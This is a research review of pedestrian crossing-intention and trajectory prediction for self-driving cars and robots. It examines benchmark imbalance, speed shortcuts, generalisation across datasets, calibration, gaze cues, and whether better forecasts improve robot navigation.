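A single score is not enough, because the datasets differ widely in the share of people who cross. The counts below come from *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022). The last two columns show what a program would score without looking at the video, if the test footage had the same share of people who cross.

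| Dataset | Pedestrians | Number who cross | Accuracy if the answer is always "not crossing" | F1 if the answer is always "crossing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAADbeh | 648 | 402 (62%) | 38% | 0.77 |
| JAADall | 2,580 | 490 (19%) | 81% | 0.32 |
| PIE | 1,842 | 512 (28%) | 72% | 0.44 |

An accuracy of 81% on JAADall or an F1 of 0.77 on JAADbeh therefore doesn't show by itself that a predictor works. For example, *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) lists a network called MultiRNN with an F1 of 0.74 on a JAAD test set of 126 people. Its AUC on the same set is 0.50, which means it ranked people no better than chance.

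### Current scores

The best recent results on PIE look strong. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, September 2026) presents a model that first forecasts where the pedestrian will appear in the image over the next two seconds and how fast the car will be going. It combines these forecasts with the camera images and a map of where the pedestrian is relative to the road, the pavement, other people and vehicles. Landry and Akhloufi compare it with earlier models, including SF-GRU (2020), PedFormer (2023), GTransPDM (2025) and LSOP-Net (2025).

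| Model | PIE accuracy | PIE AUC | PIE F1 | JAADall accuracy | JAADall AUC | JAADall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajFusionNet+ | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GTransPDM | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| LSOP-Net | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| PedFormer | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| SF-GRU | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

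On PIE, TrajFusionNet+ identifies 88% of the people who cross, and 86% of its "crossing" predictions are correct. Its accuracy and F1 are the same as PedFormer's in 2023, so progress has been slow. Because the classes in JAADall are imbalanced, PedFormer can have the highest accuracy on it while missing more than half of the people who cross.

Vision-language models can attempt the task without training on these datasets. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang gave GPT-4V 16 frames with a red box around the pedestrian and searched automatically for the best wording of the question. GPT-4V reached an accuracy of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.73 on PIE. They report much higher scores for the specialised network PIP-Net, 0.91 and 0.84, although they describe vision-language models as superior to conventional ones. GPT-4V is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

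### Does the driver give the answer away?

A human drove the car that recorded the PIE dataset. If the driver saw someone about to cross and braked, the car's speed reflects the driver's prediction. A network could then score well by detecting that the car had slowed, without learning anything about the pedestrian.

*Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence for this worry. In PIE, most people who crossed did so when the car was stationary or moving slowly. A model given only the car's speed reached an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.74. The same paper lists PCPA, a well-known network that also uses the pedestrian's position, pose and surroundings, at 0.86 and 0.77. The comparison is rough, because this study predicts only half a second ahead, but it suggests that information about the pedestrian adds surprisingly little.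 Azarmi and colleagues conclude that a model trained on speed seems to learn the driver's behaviour instead of the pedestrian's.

Another test shuffled one input at a time between videos to find out what five trained networks relied on. A network might receive one pedestrian's movements with the speed of a car from another recording. If its accuracy fell, it had been using the shuffled input.

| Shuffled input | Average fall in accuracy |
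|---|---|
| Pedestrian's position and size in the image | 9.1 points |
| Car's speed | 5.1 points |
| Image of the pedestrian and nearby surroundings | 4.7 points |
| Body pose | 1.3 points |

Pose mattered least of the inputs, even though one would most expect it to show signs of what someone is about to do, such as a shift of weight towards the road. This may be partly because software estimates pose badly for distant or half-hidden people.

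The networks did worst when the car's speed was misleading. Seventeen people in the test footage crossed while the car was accelerating, and the five networks correctly predicted between two and seven of these crossings. Another 28 people crossed while the car had a green light and was turning into the road they were crossing, and the networks predicted between six and 13 of those. These samples are small, and they exclude people who didn't cross, whom a network biased towards "not crossing" would have classified correctly. But a warning would be most useful when someone steps out in front of an accelerating car.

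The shortcut still affects current models. When Landry and Akhloufi removed the car's speed from TrajFusionNet+, its F1 on PIE fell from 0.87 to 0.81 and its recall fell from 88% to 76%. This may understate the effect, since a network can still infer the car's motion from how the scene changes between frames. GPT-4V's accuracy on validation footage rose from 0.62 to 0.72 when a prompt about posture and body orientation also described how the car's speed had changed.

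A car's speed can be a legitimate clue for these models, because pedestrians watch the car too. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) notes that people often take a slow approach as a sign that the driver is giving way. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) found that people seem to treat an increase in the time before a car arrives as a signal that they can cross. In these cases the car's slowing helps cause the crossing, so a good predictor should use it. But a red light can also stop the car and let the pedestrian cross at the same moment, without either reacting to the other.

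All three explanations are plausible, and recordings of human driving mix them together. They have very different consequences for a self-driving car, which has no human to brake first. If the planner slows the car only after the predictor forecasts a crossing, and the predictor forecasts a crossing only after the car slows, the warning comes too late. The predictor would be useful only for predicting whether the pedestrian will cross if the car slows down.

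Azarmi and colleagues propose replacing the car's speed as an input with the rate at which its distance to the pedestrian changes. This ties the input to the pedestrian, but for someone standing still straight ahead, the rate is the car's speed. A cleaner test would score models only on footage from before the driver reacted.

### Eleven predictors on unfamiliar footage

Researchers usually train and test pedestrian-intent models on different pedestrians from the same dataset, so the lighting, the camera and the local habits stay the same. To find out what happens when these change, Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven kinds of network on PIE, JAADbeh and JAADall separately, then tested each trained network on all three.

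The eleven networks covered most of the methods then in use. Two looked only at the last frame, three were general networks for processing video, and six were designed or adapted to combine inputs such as pose, position and images of the scene. Every network used the standard 16 frames and the standard training and test splits. Gesnouin and colleagues left out the car's speed because JAAD does not record it as a number, so the networks could infer the driver's braking only from the images and the pedestrian's changing size in them.

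Every network did much worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse. Some scored below random guessing weighted by the share of people who cross. The networks did well only when trained on JAADall and tested on JAADbeh, which says little about generalisation because JAADall contains JAADbeh. They did poorly when trained on JAADbeh and tested on JAADall.

The ranking of the networks also did not hold across the datasets. No method was clearly best, and general video networks did about as well as those built for pedestrians. Small improvements on a single dataset, which papers commonly present as progress, may therefore reflect the quirks of its footage.

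Gesnouin and colleagues also averaged the predictions of three copies of each network, one trained on each dataset. This test is easier because at least one copy had always trained on footage like the test footage. AUC still ranged only from 0.50 to 0.78 on PIE, from 0.51 to 0.63 on JAADbeh and from 0.56 to 0.76 on JAADall. VGG16, which uses a single frame, had the highest AUC on JAADall. The highest F1 on JAADbeh was 0.76, no better than always predicting "crossing".

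### When the stated probabilities are wrong

A planner that slows the car whenever the chance of crossing passes some threshold needs that chance to be about right. Gesnouin and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into groups by confidence, meaning the probability that the network gave to the answer it chose. They then compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

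ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m - confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m, and n is the total. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It makes another 40 with an average confidence of 0.6, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group, here 0.10.

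Two networks can be about equally good at distinguishing pedestrians who will cross from those who won't, yet differ greatly in calibration. In the averaged test on JAADall, ResNet had an AUC of 0.63 and PCPA 0.64, with F1 scores of 0.37 and 0.38. ResNet was better calibrated on average, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 against PCPA's 0.12, but its error in its worst group of predictions was larger, at 0.44 against 0.28. Which network would be safer depends on whether the pedestrians in ResNet's worst group are near the car.

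A low expected calibration error does not make a predictor useful. A program that gave every pedestrian in PIE a 28% chance of crossing would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it could not distinguish those who will cross from those who won't.

Gesnouin and colleagues also tried to improve calibration in I3D, one of the general video networks. Training it first on a large collection of sports videos cut its ECE from about 0.21 to 0.03 when it was then trained and tested on PIE. Another method, temperature scaling, uses held-out data to make all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. It gave the lowest average ECE in the usual test, 0.042, but this doubled to 0.085 in the averaged test, so a correction learned on one set of streets apparently did not carry over to others. A method that treats the weights in the network's last layer as uncertain did better,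 with its average ECE falling from 0.070 in the usual test to 0.042 in the averaged test.

In 2026, Landry and Akhloufi trained single models on PIE and JAADall together, without the car's speed. This is also easier than testing on an unfamiliar dataset. Compared with training on each dataset separately, also without speed, joint training slightly lowered TrajFusionNet+'s F1 score, from 0.81 to 0.77 on PIE and from 0.71 to 0.65 on JAADall. One older network ended up labelling everyone in JAADall as crossing, which gave it perfect recall but an accuracy of 20%.

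These results count against crossing predictors trained on a few thousand examples. PIE, for instance, provides only 4,770 training sequences for the crossing task. The results are much weaker evidence against the case for learning from data, because its advocates rely on recordings from fleets of cars.

### Busier streets and darker ones

*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 5,000 pedestrians in Indian traffic. It was drawn from over 100 hours of driving by day and night, often on streets without signals or crosswalks. The car was moving in much more of the footage than in PIE, where many frames were filmed from a stationary car and are easier to interpret.

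The IDD-PeD paper tests eight crossing predictors and reports a fall in performance of up to 15%. That figure refers to PCPA, the best of the eight on IDD-PeD, whose AUC fell from 0.86 on PIE to 0.71. Its F1 fell much further, from 0.77 to 0.33. MaskPCPA, which matched or beat PCPA on the older datasets, fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in AUC. IDD-PeD has its own training set, so these figures mainly show that its footage is harder, rather than that a model trained on footage from Toronto fails in India.

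Why it is harder is less clear. PCPA's AUC was 0.74 by day and 0.65 at night, which fits the idea that networks struggle with dark images. But PCPA scored higher where there were no signals or crosswalks (0.72) than where there were some (0.66), although Bokkasam and colleagues expected their absence to make people less predictable.

In both the Toronto and Indian datasets, pedestrians approach the road, hesitate and adjust their pace to the traffic. In one example from Toronto, the driver gives way and the pedestrian crosses, whereas in the Indian example the driver keeps going and the pedestrian does not cross. The two pedestrians may well have wanted the same thing, but the benchmark gives them opposite labels because the drivers behaved differently. A network that had learned the Toronto pattern would make the wrong prediction in India even if it had inferred the pedestrian's intention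 correctly.

*NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) covers only pedestrians at night. The dataset, from November 2026, has 244 labelled pedestrians in Amsterdam, Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Madrid, New York and Tokyo. Takken and You showed 115 two-second clips to Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.5 and five licensed drivers. Each clip ended just before the pedestrian either crossed or didn't.

| Who predicted | Accuracy | F1 |
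|---|---|---|
| Five people, on average | 88% | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 0.43 |
| Always "not crossing" | 72% | 0 |

Only 32 of the 115 pedestrians crossed, so Gemini would have been more accurate if it had answered "not crossing" every time. The human score shows that the clips contain information the two models didn't use. The study has no matching daytime clips, so it can't show how much darkness contributed to the models' errors. It also tested no specialised predictors, and one person assigned all the labels.

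Its individual cases are more revealing than its averages. In Madrid, both models and all five people predicted that a pedestrian standing still at the roadside would stay there. The pedestrian, who had presumably wanted to cross all along, crossed when the traffic light changed. The clip did not show the light. In Buenos Aires, all five people predicted that a pedestrian coming quickly towards the road from behind a large object would cross. The pedestrian stopped at the last moment, as both models had predicted.

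### Can a crossing score show that a machine reads intentions?

Suppose a program could identify pedestrians' intentions perfectly. Of 100 pedestrians, 40 want to cross, but 12 of them let the car go first, so 28 cross, about the same share as in PIE. If the program predicts that all 40 will cross, it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.70, an accuracy of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.82. TrajFusionNet+ has an accuracy of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.87 on PIE, so the program would rank below a network that gets part of its score from the car's speed.

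It would also be a mistake to conclude from correct predictions of actions that a network recognises intentions. A network that predicted all 100 actions correctly would give the 12 people who wanted to cross but waited the same label as the people standing at a bus stop. It might have inferred that the 12 wanted to cross, or it might only have learned that people rarely step out in front of a car moving at that speed. The difference could matter on the road, because the 12 may set off as soon as the car slows, while the people at the bus stop will not.

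Researchers could use PIE's intention ratings to test whether a crossing predictor has learned anything about wanting to cross. They could take the pedestrians who did not cross, separate those whom raters thought wanted to from those whom they thought did not, and train a probe on the predictor's internal activity to distinguish the two groups. If the probe did so better than the car's speed and the pedestrian's position allow, that would be evidence that the predictor had learned something about wanting to cross, or at least about what makes people look as if they want to.

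To measure more than apparent intent, researchers would need to know what the pedestrians wanted. Brooks and Szafir solved a similar problem in their grid experiment by telling participants what to believe about the robot. On a closed test street, researchers could give volunteers a destination and let them decide when to cross. The data would then include each volunteer's true goal as well as their actions.

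## Whether knowing where a person is looking helps

Giving volunteers a destination would show what they wanted, but not whether they had seen the car. Head direction is one of the few signs of attention that a camera can detect at a distance. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (2020), a survey, gives the usual reason for tracking it, which is that someone facing the car has probably seen it and will allow for it, while someone who hasn't seen it may step into the road.

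### Looking, noticing and eye contact

This reasoning relies on inferring what a person knows from where she is looking, and that inference can be wrong. The woman at the kerb may be facing the car but watching for the bus behind it. She may also be looking at the shop after hearing the car or noticing it two seconds ago. Eye contact is different because it requires two people who each see the other looking, and a driverless car has no driver for her to make eye contact with.

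A pedestrian who has noticed the car may still misjudge its speed or expect it to stop for her. A camera can observe only where she is looking. In *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation*, Roth, Stapel and colleagues (2022) use head direction as a proxy for awareness because awareness "cannot be determined directly".

### Most people look, and many then cross

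In *Agreeing To Cross*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017) studied how pedestrians behaved in the clips that make up JAAD. At crossings without signals, people looked at approaching cars before crossing in more than 90% of cases. Most of them looked for a second or longer, and about a tenth only glanced. Nobody crossed without looking when the car was less than two seconds away. When people crossed without looking, the car was usually more than ten seconds away or already stopping.

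Whether people crossed after looking depended on how soon the car would arrive, how the driver reacted and what kind of crossing it was. Without a traffic signal, most people who crossed did so after the driver slowed or stopped. A few crossed while the car was speeding up, because it was far away or because they could see it would soon have to stop in a traffic jam. Others didn't cross even though the driver had stopped, and some of them waved the car on.

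Of the 316 pedestrians who looked before deciding, 224 crossed and 92 did not. A car that treated looking as a sign that the person would wait would have been wrong in 71% of these cases. This percentage doesn't apply to ordinary streets, because JAAD over-represents clips with interactions, but it shows that looking is a normal part of crossing.

In a simulation from *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), pedestrians learned by trial and error how to cross and where to look. Those that were penalised for hurrying learned to watch the car when it affected their safety, while those that could dash across without penalty did not.

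### What pedestrians can see through a windscreen

Pedestrians often say they rely on eye contact. Schwartz and Gronier (2025), in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival…*, cite a survey in which 84% said they try to make eye contact with drivers. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, tested whether people can see well enough to make eye contact. They showed 180 people photographs of a car taken from 5 to 30 metres away in nine kinds of light, and asked whether the driver was looking ahead or at the camera.

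At 15 metres, 91% of the answers were "I can't see", and at 5 metres about 60% were. When people did give an answer, they were right only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. A car at 25 mph covers 15 metres in 1.3 seconds, and by then most pedestrians have decided whether to cross. AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that people base the decision on how the car is moving. Photographs on a home computer are a harder test than a real street, but windscreen reflections are a problem in both.

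This result is about what pedestrians can learn from watching cars. It doesn't show that a car gains nothing from watching pedestrians, whose heads are not behind reflective glass. AlAdawy and colleagues distinguish looking to communicate from looking to see. If pedestrians judge a car by its motion, they usually have to look at it first, so someone who hasn't looked may lack the information she needs. The experiment therefore strengthens the case for designing cars to track where pedestrians look.

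### Head direction in a path predictor

*Context-based Pedestrian Path Prediction* (Kooij, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) models a pedestrian walking towards the kerb as a car approaches. The model treats her as either walking or standing, and estimates how likely she is to switch based on whether she has seen the car, whether she and the car are on a collision course, and whether she has reached the kerb.

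To judge what she has seen, software compares her head with eight possible directions. In the training data, a head pointing within 45 degrees of the camera counted as seeing the car. The model then applies a simple memory rule:

has seen the car = had seen it before OR sees it now

One look therefore counts as awareness for the rest of the encounter.

Kooij and colleagues tested the model on 58 staged recordings of four men. When a man saw the car and stopped, the full model predicted his position one second ahead up to 39 centimetres more accurately than a version without this context. This gain is useful because, as they note, an error of 30 centimetres can change whether a person appears to be in the car's path.

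The table shows how well the forecasts did when the man and the car were on a collision course. Each score is the average logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to his true position one second later. Higher scores are better, and a drop of 1 means the density fell by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the man did | No context | Head direction only | Full model | Full model with ideal measurements |
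|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the car and crossed | -0.33 | -0.17 | -0.48 | -0.32 |
| Saw the car and stopped | -1.26 | -1.13 | -0.33 | -0.12 |
| Saw the car and crossed anyway | -0.13 | -0.15 | -0.90 | -3.67 |

Almost all the improvement came from cases where the man saw the car and stopped, and head direction helped little in those cases without the other context. When the man walked out without seeing the car, the full model did slightly worse than the version without context, which already predicted that he would keep walking. In this test, head direction was mainly useful for identifying when the car could be less cautious.

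Head direction was also a poor guide when someone looked and crossed anyway. Ideal measurements, including perfect readings of head direction, made the full model's forecasts much worse in these cases, cutting the density by a further factor of 16. Kooij and colleagues had left such cases out of the training data, so the model had learned that people who see a car on a collision course stop. They regard the low density as useful because a system could use it to detect unusual behaviour and fall back on a simpler forecast. That helps only if the system detects the mistake while the car still has time to brake.

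Roth and colleagues later built a model that keeps the same memory rule but adds the driver's awareness of the pedestrian. In 93 staged encounters, forecasts 1.5 seconds ahead improved when someone stopped or braked, and were about as good as before when nobody changed their motion.

### Detecting a look from a camera

In *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?*, Belkada, Bertoni and colleagues (2021) describe their task as detecting eye contact, but their main method doesn't examine the pupils. An existing program locates 17 points on the body, including the eyes, ears and hips. A small network then predicts from the positions of these points whether the person is looking at the camera.

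The LOOK dataset, built for testing on varied streets, contains 7,944 pedestrians from four cities. Four online workers judged each image, and a label counted if at least three agreed. The labels record whether someone appears to be looking at the camera, not whether they have noticed the car.

The network reached an average precision of 86% on JAAD. This score summarises how often the people it flags really are looking, across stricter and looser thresholds. On LOOK it scored 96%, or 92.5% when trained only on JAAD, so it worked much better on unfamiliar footage than the crossing predictors did. Using points on the head alone worked about as well as using points on the whole body, and adding close-up images of the eyes made the results slightly worse. *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (2026) describes a newer dataset that marks people's faces as well as their bodies, so researchers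 don't have to guess where the head is.

Two details make these scores less impressive for use in a car. On JAAD, average precision fell from 88% for the people who appear largest in the image to 79% for those who appear smallest. The smallest are usually the farthest away, and early warning about them would be most useful. The test also used equal numbers of people looking and not looking, whereas only 18% of labelled appearances in JAAD show someone looking.

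Suppose a detector flags 90% of the people who are looking and wrongly flags 10% of those who are not. In a test where half the people are looking, 90% of the people it flags are actually looking. If only 18% of people are looking, that falls to 66%.

A rule that treats a person as aware from the first detected look onward can magnify the effect of such errors. The camera used by Kooij and colleagues recorded 16 frames a second. If a detector wrongly reported a look in 5% of frames, and the errors were independent, it would make at least one such error within a second 56% of the time. The effect would be smaller in practice, because real errors tend to cluster and the Kooij model uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. But a single false detection could still make a car treat someone as aware of it when she has never seen it.

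### Measuring gaze in virtual reality

A headset can track the eyes directly, which a car's camera usually can't do. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, Li, Feng and Krueger (2026) had 51 people walk across a virtual shopping street while automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h. The shuttles came from three angles, alone or in pairs, and either gave way or kept their speed. Some also signalled whether they would stop.

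Li and colleagues used 537 trials to train and test a network that predicted two seconds of a person's movement from the previous two. The basic version used the person's position and speed and the distance to the shuttles. They then added other information and measured the average error at the end of the forecast.

| Information added | Error after two seconds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.90 cm | |
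| Whether the person is looking at a shuttle | 24.12 cm | 0.9% worse |
| Head direction | 23.19 cm | 3.0% better |
| Eye direction | 22.95 cm | 4.0% better |
| Situation | 22.66 cm | 5.2% better |
| Eye direction and situation | 21.88 cm | 8.5% better |

"Situation" covers the angle of approach, the number and spacing of shuttles, the signal, and whether the shuttle gives way. The rows for head and eye direction use the best of several encodings. Gaze helped most when the shuttle approached from the edge of a person's view and the person had to turn to see it.

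These gains are small, at about two centimetres for the best combination. Eye direction helped only slightly more than head direction, which is encouraging for cars that can detect only heads.

A simple label for whether a person was looking at a shuttle didn't help. Li and colleagues suggest that such a label leaves out useful detail about how the eyes move, since people often shift their gaze before they turn. If so, the improvement came from using gaze as an early sign of movement, not from knowing who was aware of the shuttle.

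Another likely reason is that nearly all participants were aware of the shuttles. They watched them for more than four seconds on average before crossing, so there were few unaware people for the label to distinguish. Participants were mostly university students, and their only task was to reach a goal safely. The study therefore provides little evidence about someone absorbed in her phone, for whom an estimate of attention would matter most.

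### Why a look should not reassure the car

In the same trials, looking at a shuttle was a weak sign that a person would wait for it. In the 271 trials in which the shuttles did not give way, people watched them for an average of 5.3 seconds before crossing, but in 82 of those trials they still crossed ahead of the first shuttle. People may take more risks in virtual reality, but they also had about four seconds before the shuttle reached them, so many of these crossings were probably sensible.

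Drivers seem to treat a pedestrian's look as a sign that the pedestrian wants to cross. Schwartz and Gronier describe a study in which drivers approached faster and braked less smoothly when they had not made eye contact with a pedestrian, but they also note that other research finds such cues are rarely used. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) includes a similar case, in which a pedestrian stands still at a crosswalk while keeping eye contact with the car, and the network correctly predicts that the pedestrian will cross.

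If the woman at the kerb looks towards the car, it is therefore more likely that she has noticed it and that she wants to cross. Suppose 90% of people who want to cross look towards the car, and 30% of people going to the bus stop also look that way to check for the bus. With the earlier prior of 0.3, the probability that she wants to cross rises to 0.56 if she looks and falls to 0.06 if she doesn't.

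So while she is standing still, not looking may only mean that she has no interest in the road. Belkada and colleagues report that just 9% of labelled appearances in PIE show someone looking at the camera, so a car that slowed for everyone who wasn't looking would slow for almost everyone.

The case for caution is much stronger once the pedestrian walks towards the road. By then she probably wants to cross, and the car has to predict whether she will stop. If she hasn't looked, there is little reason to expect her to stop. Even if she has looked, she will stop only if she noticed this car, judged its speed correctly and doesn't expect it to give way.

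The two possible errors also differ in how serious they are. In the earlier example, a woman who wants to cross steps out with a probability of 0.02 if she has seen the car and 0.73 if she has not. If one in ten people who look fail to notice the car, the true probability after a look is about 0.09, roughly 4.5 times what a car would estimate if it treated every look as awareness. Treating an aware person as unaware usually causes a delay of a few seconds.

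Suppose a designer considers hitting a pedestrian 1,000 times as bad as slowing down needlessly. The car should then keep its speed only if the chance of hitting her is below 0.1%. When the car is too close to stop, the fact that she looked at it justifies keeping speed only if fewer than one in 1,000 people who look then step in front of it.

Glances are even less reliable. Rasouli and colleagues found that people glance when they are already fairly confident about the car, for instance because it is slow or far away. A glance may therefore be the last thing a pedestrian does before stepping out. If the car then speeds up, the pedestrian still counts as aware under the memory rule, despite having decided to cross when the car was moving more slowly.

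Information about where a person is looking therefore suits the earlier rule for estimates of intention, that they can make a car's limits stricter but never looser. The car would slow down earlier for someone walking towards the road with her head turned away, but it would treat someone who had looked at it the same as any other person approaching the kerb. This gives up most of the benefit that Kooij and colleagues measured. The extra caution would matter most for people still some way from the kerb, before their movement alone gives the car a reason to brake. None of these experiments measured how many collisions this caution would prevent.

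## Whether better prediction makes robots and cars safer

Knowing more about a person prevents a collision only if it changes what the machine does. Suppose one model gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 0.3 probability of crossing, and a better model gives 0.5. A car that slows down whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1 will slow down in both cases. The car also keeps replanning as it approaches, so it can often replace a poor forecast before the mistake matters.

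### How researchers grade a forecast

The usual measure is displacement error, the distance between a person's predicted position and her true position. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of this distance over all T steps of the forecast, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1 / T) × Σ |predicted position - true position|

Suppose a woman is walking across a robot's path at 1.5 m/s, and a forecast of her next 4.8 seconds, in 12 steps, assumes she is walking at 1.2 m/s. The forecast is off by 12 cm after the first step and 1.44 m after the last, so its average displacement error (ADE) is 78 cm. A forecast that got her speed right but placed her 78 cm too far to one side throughout would have the same ADE. The robot is more likely to cross in front of her without enough time if it uses the first forecast. *How Human Motion Prediction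 Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of speed error as an example of what ADE conceals.

Average error also hides rare mistakes. A model might misplace 999 pedestrians by 40 cm each and one woman, who turns into the road, by 3 metres. Correcting her forecast might save her life, but it would lower the average error by only 3 mm. Halving the other errors would lower it by 20 cm and might not change the car's path at all.

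### Constant velocity as a rival

Constant-velocity prediction was once hard to beat even on average error. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) tested it on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including university campuses. Each method was given 3.2 seconds of movement and predicted the next 4.8. Constant velocity was off by 39 cm on average, while two of the best neural networks of the time were off by 44 and 45 cm.

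The networks did badly partly because they had learned how people moved in particular places. In four of the recordings most people walked across the image, but in the fifth, outside a hotel, they mostly walked up and down it. A simple network trained on the other four had an error of 159 cm at the hotel. When Schöller and colleagues gave it relative movements instead of positions and randomly rotated the training paths, the error fell to 30 cm, still slightly worse than the 27 cm from assuming constant velocity.

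Learned predictors have since become more accurate than constant velocity on this benchmark. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports an average error of 29 cm and a final error of 51 cm, compared with 39 and 83 cm for constant velocity in the older study. The new network still rounds off sharp turns. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) found that constant velocity approximates most pedestrian movement well but misses some common behaviour.

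Some reported gains also depend on how many guesses a network gets. Researchers often let it predict 20 paths and score only the one closest to the path the person took. When Schöller and colleagues added random changes of direction to constant velocity and scored it the same way, its error fell to 28 cm, compared with 32 cm for Social GAN, a network designed to generate several possible paths. A robot can't pick the best of 20 paths because it doesn't know which one the person will take.

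### Robots among people

*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) tested whether Social GAN's forecasts made a robot safer. It used the balancing Honda robot and the 3.6 by 4.5 metre space from the *Winding Through* experiments. In the cooperative condition, three people walked naturally between the corners. In the aggressive condition, one person walked straight ahead and left it to the robot to avoid a collision. In the distracted condition, one person set off across the room and then quickly turned back.

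The same planner used either a constant-velocity prediction, one path predicted by Social GAN, or 20 such paths. Each method had 20 trials with cooperative walkers and 10 in each of the other conditions. The table gives the average displacement error.

| Walkers | Constant velocity | Social GAN, one path | Social GAN, 20 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.39 m | 0.36 m | 0.26 m |
| Aggressive | 0.33 m | 0.39 m | 0.28 m |
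| Distracted | 0.46 m | 0.50 m | 0.35 m |

The 20-path version had the lowest error every time, but Poddar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the methods in how close the robot came to people or how long it took to reach its goal. With 10 or 20 trials per method, the experiment is good evidence against a large benefit, but it could easily have missed a modest one. The 20-path version was often safer than the others with aggressive walkers, and people said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable when it used the network.

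Poddar and colleagues suggest that the forecasts were still too inaccurate, since errors were often close to a metre in a room less than four metres wide. The planner may also have mattered, because it chose between ten directions spaced 36 degrees apart, so moving a predicted position by 10 cm would often leave the best direction unchanged.

Aslam, Derajic and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (August 2025). They ran a delivery robot through ten scripted scenes with one to three pedestrians, once using a small neural network to predict the pedestrians' movement and once assuming constant velocity. The table gives averages for each number of pedestrians. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so lower values mean smoother movement.

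| Pedestrians | Predictor | Closest distance | Time to goal | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network | 0.50 m | 14.8 s | 0.13 m/s³ |
| 1 | Constant velocity | 0.31 m | 18.8 s | 0.19 m/s³ |
| 2 | Network | 0.30 m | 24.8 s | 0.17 m/s³ |
| 2 | Constant velocity | 0.22 m | 19.8 s | 0.17 m/s³ |
| 3 | Network | 0.26 m | 21.2 s | 0.21 m/s³ |
| 3 | Constant velocity | 0.19 m | 18.7 s | 0.30 m/s³ |

With one pedestrian, the network was better on every measure. With two or three, it kept the robot 7 or 8 cm farther from people but took longer, although the paper's conclusion describes it as faster overall. A robot using constant-velocity prediction might have gained the same distance by keeping a wider margin and accepting the delay.

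The two robots used their forecasts differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. The Honda robot's planner weighed closeness to people against progress, so a slightly wrong forecast made a path only a little less attractive. The delivery robot had to stay outside a circle around every predicted position, so a wrong forecast could rule out a good path and briefly cause the freezing robot problem. In one scene, the robot stopped abruptly when it used constant-velocity forecasts, but slowed gradually and steered around the pedestrian when it used the network's.

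Constant velocity also did unusually badly on the delivery robot. With one pedestrian, its average error was 1.66 metres, more than four times its error with cooperative walkers in the Honda experiment. The gap may arise because the forecasts covered different lengths of time, but noisy measurements could also explain it. Schöller and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to noise because it uses only a person's last two positions. Smoothing the measurements first would have made the comparison fairer. Aslam and colleagues report no significance tests and ran each scene only once per predictor, so I give their result less weight than the 120 trials by Poddar and colleagues.

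Stratton and colleagues ran a larger study with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of people built block towers in a room 3.5 metres square while a robot moved among them at up to 0.3 m/s. Depending on the trial, the robot ignored people, assumed they would stand still, assumed they would keep moving at a constant velocity, predicted their movement with a neural network, or planned on the assumption that they would cooperate with it. Lower prediction error did not make people more productive, and it had no significant relationship with how much discomfort or effort they reported. But people moved more smoothly when the error was lower.

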